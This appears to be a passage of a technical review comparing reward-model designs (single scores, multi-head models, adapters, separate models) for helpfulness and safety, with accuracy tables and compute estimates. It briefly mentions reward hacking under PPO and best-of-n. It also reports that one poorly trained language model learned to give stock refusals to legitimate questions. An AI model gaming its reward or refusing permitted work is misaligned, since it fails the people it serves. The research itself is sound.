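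A year later, single-score models did better on both halves of this benchmark than any of the original 19. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs covering many kinds of task. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.5% on helpfulness and 75.8% on harmlessness in the best-of-N format. The highest scores in the 2024 comparison were 70.5% for helpfulness, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 68.2% for harmlessness, from GPT-4o.

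Both scores rose with model size, from 68.4% and 69.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 74.7% and 75.1% at 4 billion. Even the smallest model was close to the 2024 leaders on both attributes, although Tanwar and Atanasova found that pooling caused large losses on some larger backbones.

The data probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues attribute their results to careful curation as well as scale. In the first stage, a language model wrote a guideline for each pair describing what a good response to the prompt should do, and human annotators checked some of the labels against these guidelines. Such a label already reflects whether the prompt calls for an answer or a refusal. HH-RLHF instead combines two datasets with different standards, so the reward model has to learn which standard applies.

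Liu and colleagues did not train a helpfulness-only or harmlessness-only model on the same data, so their results can't show how much, if at all, using a single score reduced accuracy. They show that a pooled model can be strong on both attributes at a size many developers can afford. Repeating Tanwar and Atanasova's three-way comparison with labels of this quality, on backbones of 8 billion parameters or more, would give much better evidence of whether pooling still causes interference in the models developers now use.

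## Do several heads on one backbone match separately trained models?

Zhang and colleagues found that their multi-head model did better than two separately trained models whose scores they combined. But its heads all scored general quality, so they were unlikely to conflict. Other researchers have given safety its own heads, but they compared these models with a single score or another multi-head design, not with separate backbones.

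### A preference head alongside attribute heads

Zhang and colleagues call their design SMORM. It puts a head for overall preference and a head for each rated attribute on one backbone, and adds the two standard losses:

loss = −log σ(w_p · f(x, y₁) − w_p · f(x, y₂)) + Σ (w_k · f(x′, y′) − rating_k)²

Here y₁ is the preferred response in a pair, y₂ is the other response, and y′ is a rated response that can come from a different dataset. The weights w_p belong to the preference head and w_k to the head for attribute k. Both terms train the backbone f. After training, a developer can score responses with the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of both kinds of score.

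The team compared these heads with models trained on only one of the two datasets. The smaller setting used 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, which has about 20,000 rated responses. The larger one used 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback, which has 240,000 responses rated by a GPT model. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and setting | Preference-only model | SMORM preference head | Attribute-only model | SMORM attribute heads |
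|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The SMORM heads did better in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was 13.9 points, for the attribute heads on Mistral in the smaller setting. But their backbone was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs that were not used to train the attribute-only model. These extra pairs probably account for much of the improvement, because accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 54.3% to 83.6% even though HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings. A developer can get this benefit without sharing a backbone by training separate models on some of each other's data, as Meta did.

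The preference head's gains are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took the preference-only results from an earlier paper, which also reports stronger single-score models. On Mistral in the smaller setting, a single-score model with an added text-generation loss reached 76.4%, 1.4 points below SMORM's preference head. So most of SMORM's 9.3-point gain over the plain single-score model could be achieved without attribute ratings.

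In the larger setting, SMORM's attribute heads got worse on Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench that contains pairs in which the worse response looks attractive.

| Base model and setting | Preference-only model | Attribute-only model | SMORM preference head | SMORM attribute heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 37.5 | 39.0 | 44.1 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 2B, larger | 38.0 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
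| Mistral 7B, smaller | 51.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 52.4 | 65.1 | 55.3 | 61.0 |

In the larger setting, the attribute-only models scored about 12 points higher than the preference-only ones. With a shared backbone, the attribute heads lost 1.7 points on Gemma and 4.1 on Mistral, while the preference heads gained 7.5 and 2.9. Sharing seems to have made the two kinds of head more alike. That helps when one head is simply weaker, but a helpfulness head and a safety head need to score responses differently when the two goals conflict. These results are only a warning sign, because heads with similar accuracies may still rank the same pairs differently.

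The balance between the losses also matters. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the attribute loss from 0.01 to 10. At 0.01, the attribute heads did slightly worse than an attribute-only model, and at 10 the preference head did slightly worse than a preference-only one. At 0.1 and 1, both kinds of head beat their baselines. Anthropic's single-score models, especially the smaller ones, were similarly sensitive to loss weights.

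### Comparisons that use the same responses

Some of the team's smaller experiments, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, remove the advantage of extra text. The researchers converted attribute ratings into preference pairs, so both kinds of head learned from the same responses.

With UltraFeedback, the preference-only model scored 52.9% on RewardBench and the attribute-only model 50.0%, while SMORM's two kinds of head scored 56.4% and 56.3%. With HelpSteer2, the attribute heads improved from 51.3% to 56.8%. These gains were smaller than in the main experiments.

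However, guessing gives 50% on these pairs, so all of these models were weak. On the safety part, the UltraFeedback models scored between 41.6% and 54.2%. Safety accuracy rose by 12.6 points for the attribute heads and fell by 0.9 points for the preference head, but differences between models this close to guessing are weak evidence of how a competent safety model would behave.

A better-performing pair of models used Skywork80K, a set of 80,000 preference pairs. The team kept HelpSteer2 ratings only for responses that also appeared in those pairs, so SMORM trained on more labels but no new text. Its preference head scored 69.6%, compared with 65.8% for the preference-only model. Their safety scores were almost the same, at 80.7% and 79.8%. This is reasonable evidence that attribute ratings can improve a shared backbone.

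### Two separate models with their scores combined

To test separate backbones directly, Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and an attribute model independently and combined their scores. They trained SMORM on the same two datasets, again with no new text in the ratings, and started every reward model from Gemma 2B. The separate pair therefore had about twice as many parameters as SMORM.

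The team tested the reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on far more preference data, then scores the chosen response. If the smaller model's scores are reliable, the gold score should keep rising as n grows. If it starts to fall, the selection is exploiting errors in the smaller model. The researchers increased n from 1 to 405, which they express as a distance from the language model's usual output:

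distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0 when n is 1 and about 5 when n is 405. They also trained the language model using PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leaves more room for reward hacking.

The separate pair had mixed results, which the paper plots without giving exact numbers. Under PPO, its gold score rose steadily and it beat two other published methods. In best-of-n, it did worse than the preference model alone, apparently because the weaker attribute model worsened the combined score. SMORM's average of both kinds of head beat the separate pair in both tests. Its preference head alone did about as well as that average, so most of the benefit came from a better backbone for judging preferences.

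This is good evidence that sharing can work at half the size. But the separate pair may have failed in best-of-n partly because of how the team combined the scores, since a developer could give a weak model less weight or ignore it on some prompts. The combination rule can have a large effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small network to weight SMORM's attribute heads differently for each prompt. Average RewardBench accuracy was 89.0% with this network and 79.9% with a plain average, using the same Mistral base and datasets. A similar network might make the separate pair's disadvantage much smaller.

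The paper also reports how the language model's attribute scores changed during PPO. When the preference-only model supplied the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM's preference head, all five rose. But the scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a backbone with that preference head and could overrate the same responses that it does. GPT-4o served as a more independent judge on 500 prompts. In the smaller setting, it preferred the language model trained with SMORM 75.7% of the time and the one trained with the preference-only model 23.8%.

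Neither test measures safety. The gold model scored overall preference, and the five attributes came from HelpSteer2, where more correct responses are usually also more helpful.

### Does the theorem cover helpfulness and safety?

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, joint training gives both kinds of head a lower expected squared error than separate training. Their proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines a model's weights. Labels for a second attribute can add information about the shared weights but cannot remove any. The added information makes the estimated weights vary less from one training set to another.

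Suppose the preference labels supply 4 units of information about a shared weight and the attribute labels add 1. The variance of the estimate is one divided by the information, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

The total error also includes bias, a systematic error that more data doesn't remove. The proof treats bias as roughly zero because it assumes a backbone with enough capacity and training to fit every attribute with one set of weights. If sharing causes a bias of 0.3, the squared error becomes 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, which is higher than the 0.25 from separate training. The earlier calculation of when sharing helps involves the same trade-off, and the theorem in effect assumes that δ, the difference between the two attributes' true values, is zero.

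The theorem also assumes that preference and attribute scores are positively correlated, but the proof depends on this less than it seems to. The proof squares the product of two heads' gradients, so opposite gradients add as much information as aligned ones. This is consistent with the earlier refusal example, where both kinds of label sharpened the feature even though the two heads gave it opposite weights. So the theorem could still hold when helpfulness and safety disagree, but not if the backbone could not represent what both attributes need.

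A second theorem does depend on the correlation. For a model with the two kinds of head, it states that

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

The constant c is positive when the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with the preference score, and ε allows for deviations from this trend. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why the preference head works well alone. But the guarantee can be too loose to preserve the ranking of two responses. If c is 0.5, ε is 2, and the responses have preference scores of 3 and 1, their average attribute scores must be at least −0.5 and −1.5. Averages of 0 and 2 satisfy both limits but reverse the ranking.

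The correlation is also an average over the dataset. If helpfulness and safety agree on four pairs in five and conflict on the fifth, with similar margins, the correlation will still be positive. A high helpfulness score should not guarantee a decent safety score, because a reward model with that guarantee would be wrong about conflicting cases like the serial-killer prompt, which matter most.

### Three ways to score helpfulness and harmlessness

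*Pragma-VL* does include a harmlessness head. It compares three reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, with the same kind of adapters and the same dataset of 7,853 preference pairs and 13,802 rated responses. Each model's final score weights helpfulness and harmlessness according to the prompt. All the weight may go to helpfulness for a harmless question, while it all goes to harmlessness for a clearly dangerous request.

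The single design has one head, which predicts only the weighted score. The sequential design first trains a backbone with a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head, then freezes the backbone and both heads and trains a small network to turn the two heads' outputs into the weighted score. The parallel design trains all three heads together on one backbone. The table gives accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2.

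| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

Each of these designs uses a single backbone, even the sequential model, which trains both of its attribute heads on the same network. Comparing them therefore can't show whether sharing a backbone harms either attribute.

The sequential design also has a disadvantage unrelated to interference. Its final network receives only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores for each response, not the prompt. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while another scores 0 and 1. The first should rank higher when only helpfulness matters, and the second when only harmlessness does. But the final network receives the same scores in both cases, so it must rank the responses in the same order. The parallel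 model's weighted head receives the backbone's full vector, which can include information about the prompt. This difference probably explains much of the 10.8-point gap in the last column.

The 4.7-point gap in harmlessness may simply come from a difference in training data. The parallel model learned attribute ratings from both the preference pairs and the separate rated set, while the sequential model's attribute heads learned only from the rated set. On pairs whose harmlessness labels differ by at least 4, both models reached 98.2%.

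The comparison between the single and parallel designs is more informative because both received labels for the weighted score. Adding the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings raised accuracy by 17.2 points, which suggests that separate labels helped the backbone learn the combined judgment. But the single-score model was unusually poor. After reinforcement learning with it, the language model beat its untrained version in only 13.94% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 29.08% on harmlessness, and it had learned to give stock refusals even to legitimate questions. With the parallel model, the rates were 62.65% and 67.91%. The single-score models from Liu and colleagues do well on both attributes, so this failure probably had more to do with the particular training run than with single scores in general.

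The labels may also understate the conflict between the attributes. GPT-4o scored every response on both attributes and chose the weights, repeating the process five times. Its instructions were to give an unexplained refusal 0 for harmlessness and count it as unhelpful, while a refusal that explained the risks and suggested safe alternatives could get the maximum harmlessness score of 2. Such a refusal can do well on both attributes, whereas in Anthropic's older data an unexplained refusal was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. GPT-4o also labelled the validation set, so the accuracies measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people.

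The paper extends the theorem from Zhang and colleagues to argue that the parallel design must have the lowest error. The required correlation holds almost by construction, because the weighted score is calculated from the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The attribute heads therefore plausibly help the weighted head, but it doesn't follow that they help each other. The proof also assumes that the sequential design fine-tunes the whole model in its second stage, but the researchers froze everything except the small final network.

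### Ten safety heads against one safety score

Safety can itself be divided into several attributes. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten safety rules, on topics such as privacy, toxic language and discrimination. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with one head per rule, using the regression loss.

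The final reward is a weighted average of the ten scores. To set the weights, the team measured the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is highest when a rule spreads its ratings evenly over the possible values:

weight of rule k ∝ e^(−H_k/2)

If two rules have entropies of 1 and 2, their weights are 62% and 38%. Low-entropy rules get more weight because, across the ten rules, those with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a correlation of −0.89 with 20 rules and a smaller rating model. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, despite being useless for ranking. The researchers consider such a rule unlikely in practice.

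They compared the ten-head model with a single-score model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows results from two starting points, both existing 8-billion-parameter reward models. "Overall" is accuracy on all 740 safety pairs in RewardBench.

| Starting model and design | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, single score | 80.8 | 100 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
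| Skywork, ten heads with equal weights | 79.4 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Skywork, ten heads with entropy weights | 91.9 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| FsfairX, single score | 46.3 | 99.3 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| FsfairX, ten heads with equal weights | 84.5 | 98.7 | 42.0 | 77.7 |
| FsfairX, ten heads with entropy weights | 90.4 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 83.1 |

The last two overall figures don't match the individual test scores, which imply about 77% and 87%. The three FsfairX models rank in the same order with either set of figures.

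Ten equally weighted heads beat the single score by 2.8 points with one starting model and lost to it by 1.6 with the other, so adding heads did not reliably help. Entropy weights improved the result in both cases. The starting model mattered even more, as a single-score model reached 82.7% when it started from Skywork but only 66.6% from ordinary Llama 3.1 weights, about the same as always favouring refusals.

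The models also differ in when they refuse, which the overall scores don't show. With the two halves of XSTest counted equally, the FsfairX single-score model averages about 89%, compared with 84% for entropy-weighted heads and 70% for equally weighted ones, so it was the best of the three at telling safe questions from dangerous ones that sound similar. Its overall score was lower mainly because it got most of Do Not Answer wrong. When training started from Skywork, the ten-head models did better on XSTest as well.

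These experiments change several things at once. The single-score model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while the ten heads learned from another language model's ratings with a different loss. If the heads are linear, their fixed weighted average is no more flexible than a single score, so the ratings, the loss or the resulting changes to the backbone must explain the difference. All ten rules favour safe responses and none measures helpfulness, so the results don't show what happens when a helpfulness head is added.

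### What a frozen backbone gives up

Freezing the backbone prevents the heads from interfering with each other, but it limits them to what the backbone already encodes. ArmoRM shows that this can be a lot. Wang and colleagues took an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained to give a single preference score, froze its backbone and fitted 19 linear heads to the backbone's output vectors. They used ordinary linear regression and ran it on a CPU. One head predicts whether a response is safe, using yes-or-no labels from BeaverTails.

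Most heads tended to give long responses higher scores, so the team subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each head's score to remove the correlation. A small gating network then uses the backbone's vector for the prompt to set the weight of each head. The table compares the resulting model with the original single-score model on the four main parts of RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
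|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single score | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| 19 heads and gating network | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

The backbone did not change, so its vectors must already have contained information that the original head wasn't using. The safety score rose by 4.4 points, and only Chat got worse among the four parts.

The gating network may explain much of the result. It can give the safety head a large weight on a dangerous prompt and a small one on a maths problem, which supplies the product r·q from the earlier toy example even if the backbone never learned it. Wang and colleagues also added a lot of data, with 8 rated datasets for the heads and 10 preference datasets for the gating network. Their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the heads, the gating and the data, or show how the same heads would perform on a trainable backbone.

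Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of freezing the backbone, though with a single preference score. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2B, once with the backbone frozen and once with it trainable. They tested both versions on held-out pairs from the training dataset, Unified-Feedback, and on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment |
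|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 |
| 40,000 | Trainable | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| 400,000 | Trainable | 72.1 | 73.4 |

Ten times as much data improved the trainable model on both tests, but not the frozen one, which had apparently reached the limit of what a head could extract from Gemma's vectors. Freezing may have worked much better for ArmoRM because its backbone had already been trained to judge responses, whereas Gemma was an ordinary chat model.

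Larger heads can recover some information that is hard to extract from a frozen backbone. *IntelliAsk* compares simple two-layer heads with small transformer heads for judging whether a research question shows effort, cites evidence and engages with the paper. On a frozen 20-billion-parameter model, the best transformer heads averaged 72% accuracy, while the simpler heads reached at most 67% in any configuration. Training the backbone too raised the best average to only 73%. But the study had only 572 annotated examples in total, so the one-point difference could easily be noise, and 572 examples may be too few to improve a large backbone. A developer with only a few hundred safety labels could reasonably start with a frozen backbone and larger heads.

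## What does each design cost to train, run and update?

A multi-head model stores and runs one backbone for all its attributes, while separate models each store and run their own. Suppose a developer wants to score five attributes with a backbone that has 8 billion weights and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying how reward models work internally, reports that ArmoRM and one of the Skywork reward models are about this size and produce vectors of exactly this length.

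Five linear heads add 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, they take up about 41 kilobytes, on top of 16 gigabytes for the backbone. Five separate models take up 80 gigabytes.

Computation also grows with the number of backbones. Passing one token through a transformer takes roughly two operations per weight, so one backbone with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, and five need about 80 billion. The heads add almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues put their preference and attribute heads on the same backbone partly because this lets them score a response in one pass, instead of the two that separate models would need.

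Separate models can differ in size, so a developer can use a small one wherever it is accurate enough, while a shared backbone has to be large enough for the hardest attribute. This narrows the gap in memory between the two designs. Han and colleagues' three reward models, with 70, 8 and 8 billion parameters, need 172 GB at 16 bits, only 23% more than the 140 GB that one 70-billion-parameter backbone with three heads would need. Three models of 70 billion parameters each would need 420 GB.

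### Training cost depends on how the labels overlap

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, with about two for the forward pass and four for calculating the gradients. If the backbones are the same size, the comparison depends on how many tokens each design processes.

If five datasets of 100,000 responses each don't overlap, a joint model trains on 500,000 responses, the same total as five separate models trained on one dataset each. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes five reward models, each trained on 35,000 preference pairs from a different interactive environment, and a sixth trained on all 175,000. One pass through the data therefore took about as much compute for the combined model as for the other five together.

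If every response has all five labels, as in HelpSteer2, a joint model reads 100,000 responses once and updates all five heads from each. Five separate models each have to read all 100,000, which costs about five times as much. For one pass through the data, the general rule is

separate cost / joint cost = average number of attributes labelled per response

If a tenth of the responses have five labels and the rest have one, the ratio is 1.4. Training separate models on some of each other's data, as Meta did, also raises the ratio because several models then process the same responses.

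The designs may also need different numbers of passes through the training data. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with three full reward models. The shared model needed one pass, while the separate models needed three each, or nine in total, to reach a similar result. But all three heads learned the same overall preference, so a helpfulness head and a safety head might not train as quickly.

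Both designs can have the same peak memory use during training, because a developer can train separate models one after another on the same GPUs. With the common Adam optimiser, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for this backbone, not counting the intermediate results.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) used adapters to train reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on safety data, which took two A100 GPUs about 24 hours per experiment. Five such runs would take about 240 GPU-hours. The main reinforcement-learning stage for the 8-billion-parameter model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) took roughly 430 GPU-hours, calculated from the published totals. Training five reward models therefore takes a noticeable amount of compute, though a developer can reuse them in many language-model runs.

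### The reward models' share of language-model training

Reward models take up a small part of the time in each PPO step. The language model writes a response one token at a time, while a reward model can process all of a finished response's tokens in parallel. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that generation took more than 68.4% of the time in an RLHF iteration. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) cites an earlier measurement of over 85%, with another 10% for updating the model, which leaves about 5% for scoring and everything else. Long reasoning also keeps generation's share high. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, that share was 80.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 86.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

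Two sources allow a rough estimate of how much time extra reward models would add to training. *RELACE* (2026), a method for training agents, includes an extra scoring pass that took 6.85 seconds of an 86.01-second iteration, or 8%. This pass does not use a reward model, but like one, it processes text that the language model has already written. If one reward model took that long, four more running one after another would add 27.4 seconds, making each iteration 32% longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that reward scoring for a 70-billion-parameter model typically takes 5 to 8 seconds of a 50- to 75-second step. Four more reward models of that size would require five times as much computation for scoring but make the step only about 40% longer.

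*MOSLIM* reports 164 total GPU-hours for its method, which uses one 7-billion-parameter reward model with three heads, and 196 for a standard method with three separate reward models of the same size. Two extra scoring passes would account for the 20% increase if each took a tenth of the shared-model method's total time. However, the two methods also train the language model differently, and *MOSLIM* doesn't break down the hours by stage, so the match may be a coincidence.

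Running the reward models at the same time can avoid much of the delay. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that scoring takes only as long as the slowest model when the models run on separate GPUs, but the times add up when they take turns on the same GPUs. Scoring can also start before a response is complete. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) send the response in chunks to the reward model, which processes each chunk while the language model writes the next.

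But extra GPUs cost money even when they save time. Yan and colleagues gave the reward model one GPU out of eight. If each of five reward models had its own GPU, only three would be left for the language model. The five models could instead share one of the 141 GB GPUs in their largest setup, since their 80 GB of weights would fit, but they would then have to split its computing power.

The way software batches responses also affects speed. Pulipaka and colleagues timed a small reward model of about 435 million parameters on a laptop GPU, scoring eight responses at a time. The model scored 10.0 responses per second when they padded every response to the same fixed length, and 53.7 when they grouped responses of similar length. A developer who runs five such models and groups responses by length could therefore score responses about as fast as one who runs a single model with fixed-length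 padding.

Memory is less of an obstacle than the 80 GB suggests, because PPO already keeps several other models loaded. Suppose the language model and the critic, which estimates future reward, each have 8 billion parameters. Training each one takes about 128 GB, and a fixed copy of the starting model takes another 16 GB. With one reward model the total is 288 GB, and with five it is 352 GB, or 22% more. On a small budget, the extra memory can still rule out separate reward models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, write that they could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because it required loading all of them.

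### What adapters save

Adapters remove most of the memory cost of separate models but little of the computation. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W for each attribute k:

W + B_k A_k

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B_k is 4,096 by 16 and A_k is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Rank-16 adapters on every linear layer of Llama 3 8B add about 42 million weights per attribute, or 84 megabytes.

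The developer stores the 16 GB backbone once, plus an adapter and a head for each attribute. Five attributes need about 16.4 GB in all.

When the model scores a response on attribute k, the first adapted layer computes Wx + B_k A_k x, where x is the layer's input. The first term is the same for every attribute, but the second differs, so the layer produces five different outputs. The next layer has five different inputs, so even the multiplication by its shared W has to be repeated for each one. Each attribute therefore needs its own forward pass, although all five passes use the same stored backbone.

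The table compares the designs for five attributes.

| Design | Weights stored | Memory at 16 bits | Operations per scored token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head model | 8.00 billion | 16 GB | 16 billion |
| One adapter per attribute | 8.21 billion | 16.4 GB | About 80 billion |
| Separate models | 40.00 billion | 80 GB | 80 billion |

Processing the five passes together can still save time. *Soft Specialists* (2026) describes training several adapters on one frozen language model and running all the variants in parallel as one enlarged batch. The GPU can then load each backbone weight once and use it for all five passes, though it still has to do the arithmetic for each.

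A developer can also restrict the adapters to the last few layers. If only the last 6 of 32 layers differ between attributes, the model can run the first 26 layers once and the last 6 once for each of five attributes. That is 56 layers of computation, compared with 32 for a multi-head model and 160 for separate models. However, this restriction limits how much the vectors can differ between attributes.

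Adapters also cut the memory needed for training from 128 GB to about 17 GB, again not counting intermediate results, because the optimiser needs memory only for the 42 million new weights. Computation falls by only about a third, since training still has to send gradients back through the frozen layers.

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) measured these savings on a small scale in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*. They trained a reward model for each of five datasets, along with a router that picks which one to use for each prompt. Using adapters instead of separate networks reduced the system from 1,110 million parameters to 197 million, while average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.8%. The adapters cut training time by only 4%, and scoring an input took 0.19 seconds instead of 0.08 because the system had to switch adapters.

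Only three of the five datasets are useful for comparing accuracy, because every design scored about 50% or almost 100% on the other two. On those three, separate models averaged 66.9%, adapters 66.4% and a single pooled model of the same base size 65.8%. This order is consistent with more independent weights helping, but the differences are small. The study also splits the data by dataset rather than by attribute, and one of the five datasets mixes Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

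Adapters may need a backbone that can already judge responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained three reward models to predict the same preference and found that adapters on an ordinary language model did poorly. They had to fine-tune the whole backbone on preference data before training the adapters. After PPO, the language model trained with adapters averaged 4.35 on MT-Bench and the one trained with three heads on a shared backbone averaged 4.20, but with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.10, this is weak evidence of a difference. Quan's adapters also started from a trained reward model, so the training compute for this design includes an initial round of ordinary reward-model training.

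The language model can use the same backbone too. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes a system that keeps one full base model in memory during PPO and adds separate adapters for the language model and the critic. This saves more memory than sharing a backbone only among reward models, but the reward model must then use the same base model as the language model.

### Updating one attribute

Safety standards change, and users find new ways around them, so a developer may want to update the safety score more often than the others. With a shared backbone, updating the safety score can change every other score too.

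In the earlier toy example, the refusal's vector is (1, 3), the full reply's is (4, 0), and the helpfulness head has weights (1, 0). Suppose new safety training moves the vectors to (2, 4) and (3, −1). The safety gap grows from 3 to 5, as intended, but the helpfulness gap shrinks from 3 to 1, even though nobody changed the helpfulness head or its data. A developer therefore has to retest every attribute after such an update and check any threshold or weight that depends on the old scores.

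The safest way to update a shared backbone is to retrain it on all the data, but this can cancel out the compute it initially saved. The next table shows how many responses each design processes, assuming 100,000 labels per attribute, one pass through the data and five later updates to the safety attribute.

| Labels | Design | Initial training | Each safety update | Total after five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
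| No overlap between datasets | Multi-head | 500,000 | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| No overlap between datasets | Separate | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All five on every response | Multi-head | 100,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| All five on every response | Separate | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

With separate datasets, frequent updates make the multi-head model three times as expensive to train. A developer could instead keep training it on the new safety labels plus a sample of the old data. That costs less, but the sample must be large enough to keep the model from getting worse at scoring the other attributes, as can happen when a model learns one task after another.

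Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the effect of replacing just one model. They kept the helpfulness reward model from *Safe RLHF* and built a new cost model from a different base, Llama 2 7B Chat, by fine-tuning only its last six layers and a new head on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They then trained a language model with each cost model and with two optimisation methods: the original adjustable multiplier and a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds a limit. The table gives the percentage of responses that human evaluators judged safe and the percentage they judged both safe and helpful.

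| Cost model | Optimisation | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Original | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

Replacing only the cost model, without retraining the helpfulness model, raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 75.3%. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose by 6.4 points. With the fixed penalty, the same replacement raised the share of safe responses by 23.3 points, so the benefit of a better safety model also depends on how the developer uses its score.

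These results show that a developer can get a clear benefit from replacing one model, but not that a safety head on a shared backbone would have gained less, because the new cost model also differed in its labels, loss and base. The test prompts and the cost model's training data both came from the team's own curated collection, so the test probably favoured the new model.

The original cost model also did surprisingly badly when the team tested it. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, it classified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of about 85% or more for their own cost models. A mismatch in the model version or the test procedure could explain part of the difference. If so, the ablation overstates the benefit of replacing the model.

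A replacement model also needs to fit the existing combination rule. The original cost score is unbounded, and anything above zero counts as unsafe, while the new score is a probability between 0 and 1. An average probability can't fall below zero, so every language model would count as unsafe under the original limit. The developer has to set a new limit and then retrain the language model before users see any benefit.

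### Missing labels and new attributes

Few datasets have labels for every attribute a developer cares about. Separate models avoid the problem, since each one trains only on responses with the relevant label. A multi-head model can also handle it by leaving the missing labels out of the loss:

loss = Σ m_k (score_k − rating_k)²

Here m_k is 1 if the response has a rating for attribute k and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier regression loss example, the squared errors were 0.64 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety. If that response had no safety rating, only the 0.64 would count. Code that treated the missing rating as a zero would add the 0.25 back and push the safety score down, even though the response was never rated for safety.

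The heads can therefore learn from entirely different responses. *MOSLIM* took its helpfulness and honesty labels from a dataset of about 65,000 examples and its harmlessness labels from another built on 3,000 harmful instructions. But training on a response with no safety label still changes the shared backbone, so it can also change the model's safety scores.

To add a sixth attribute to the 8-billion-parameter example, a developer has four main options.

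| Method | Weights to train | Extra passes per response | Existing five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head on the unchanged backbone | 4,096 | None | Unchanged |
| New adapter and head | About 42 million | One | Unchanged |
| New separate model | 8 billion | One | Unchanged |
| Retrain the backbone with six heads | 8 billion | None | May all change |

Adding a new head takes by far the least compute. The developer can run the backbone once over the labelled responses and save the vectors, which are about 8 kilobytes each, or 0.8 GB for 100,000 responses. Fitting the head then requires no further passes through the backbone. Because the backbone is frozen, this works only if the vectors already contain the information needed to score the new attribute.

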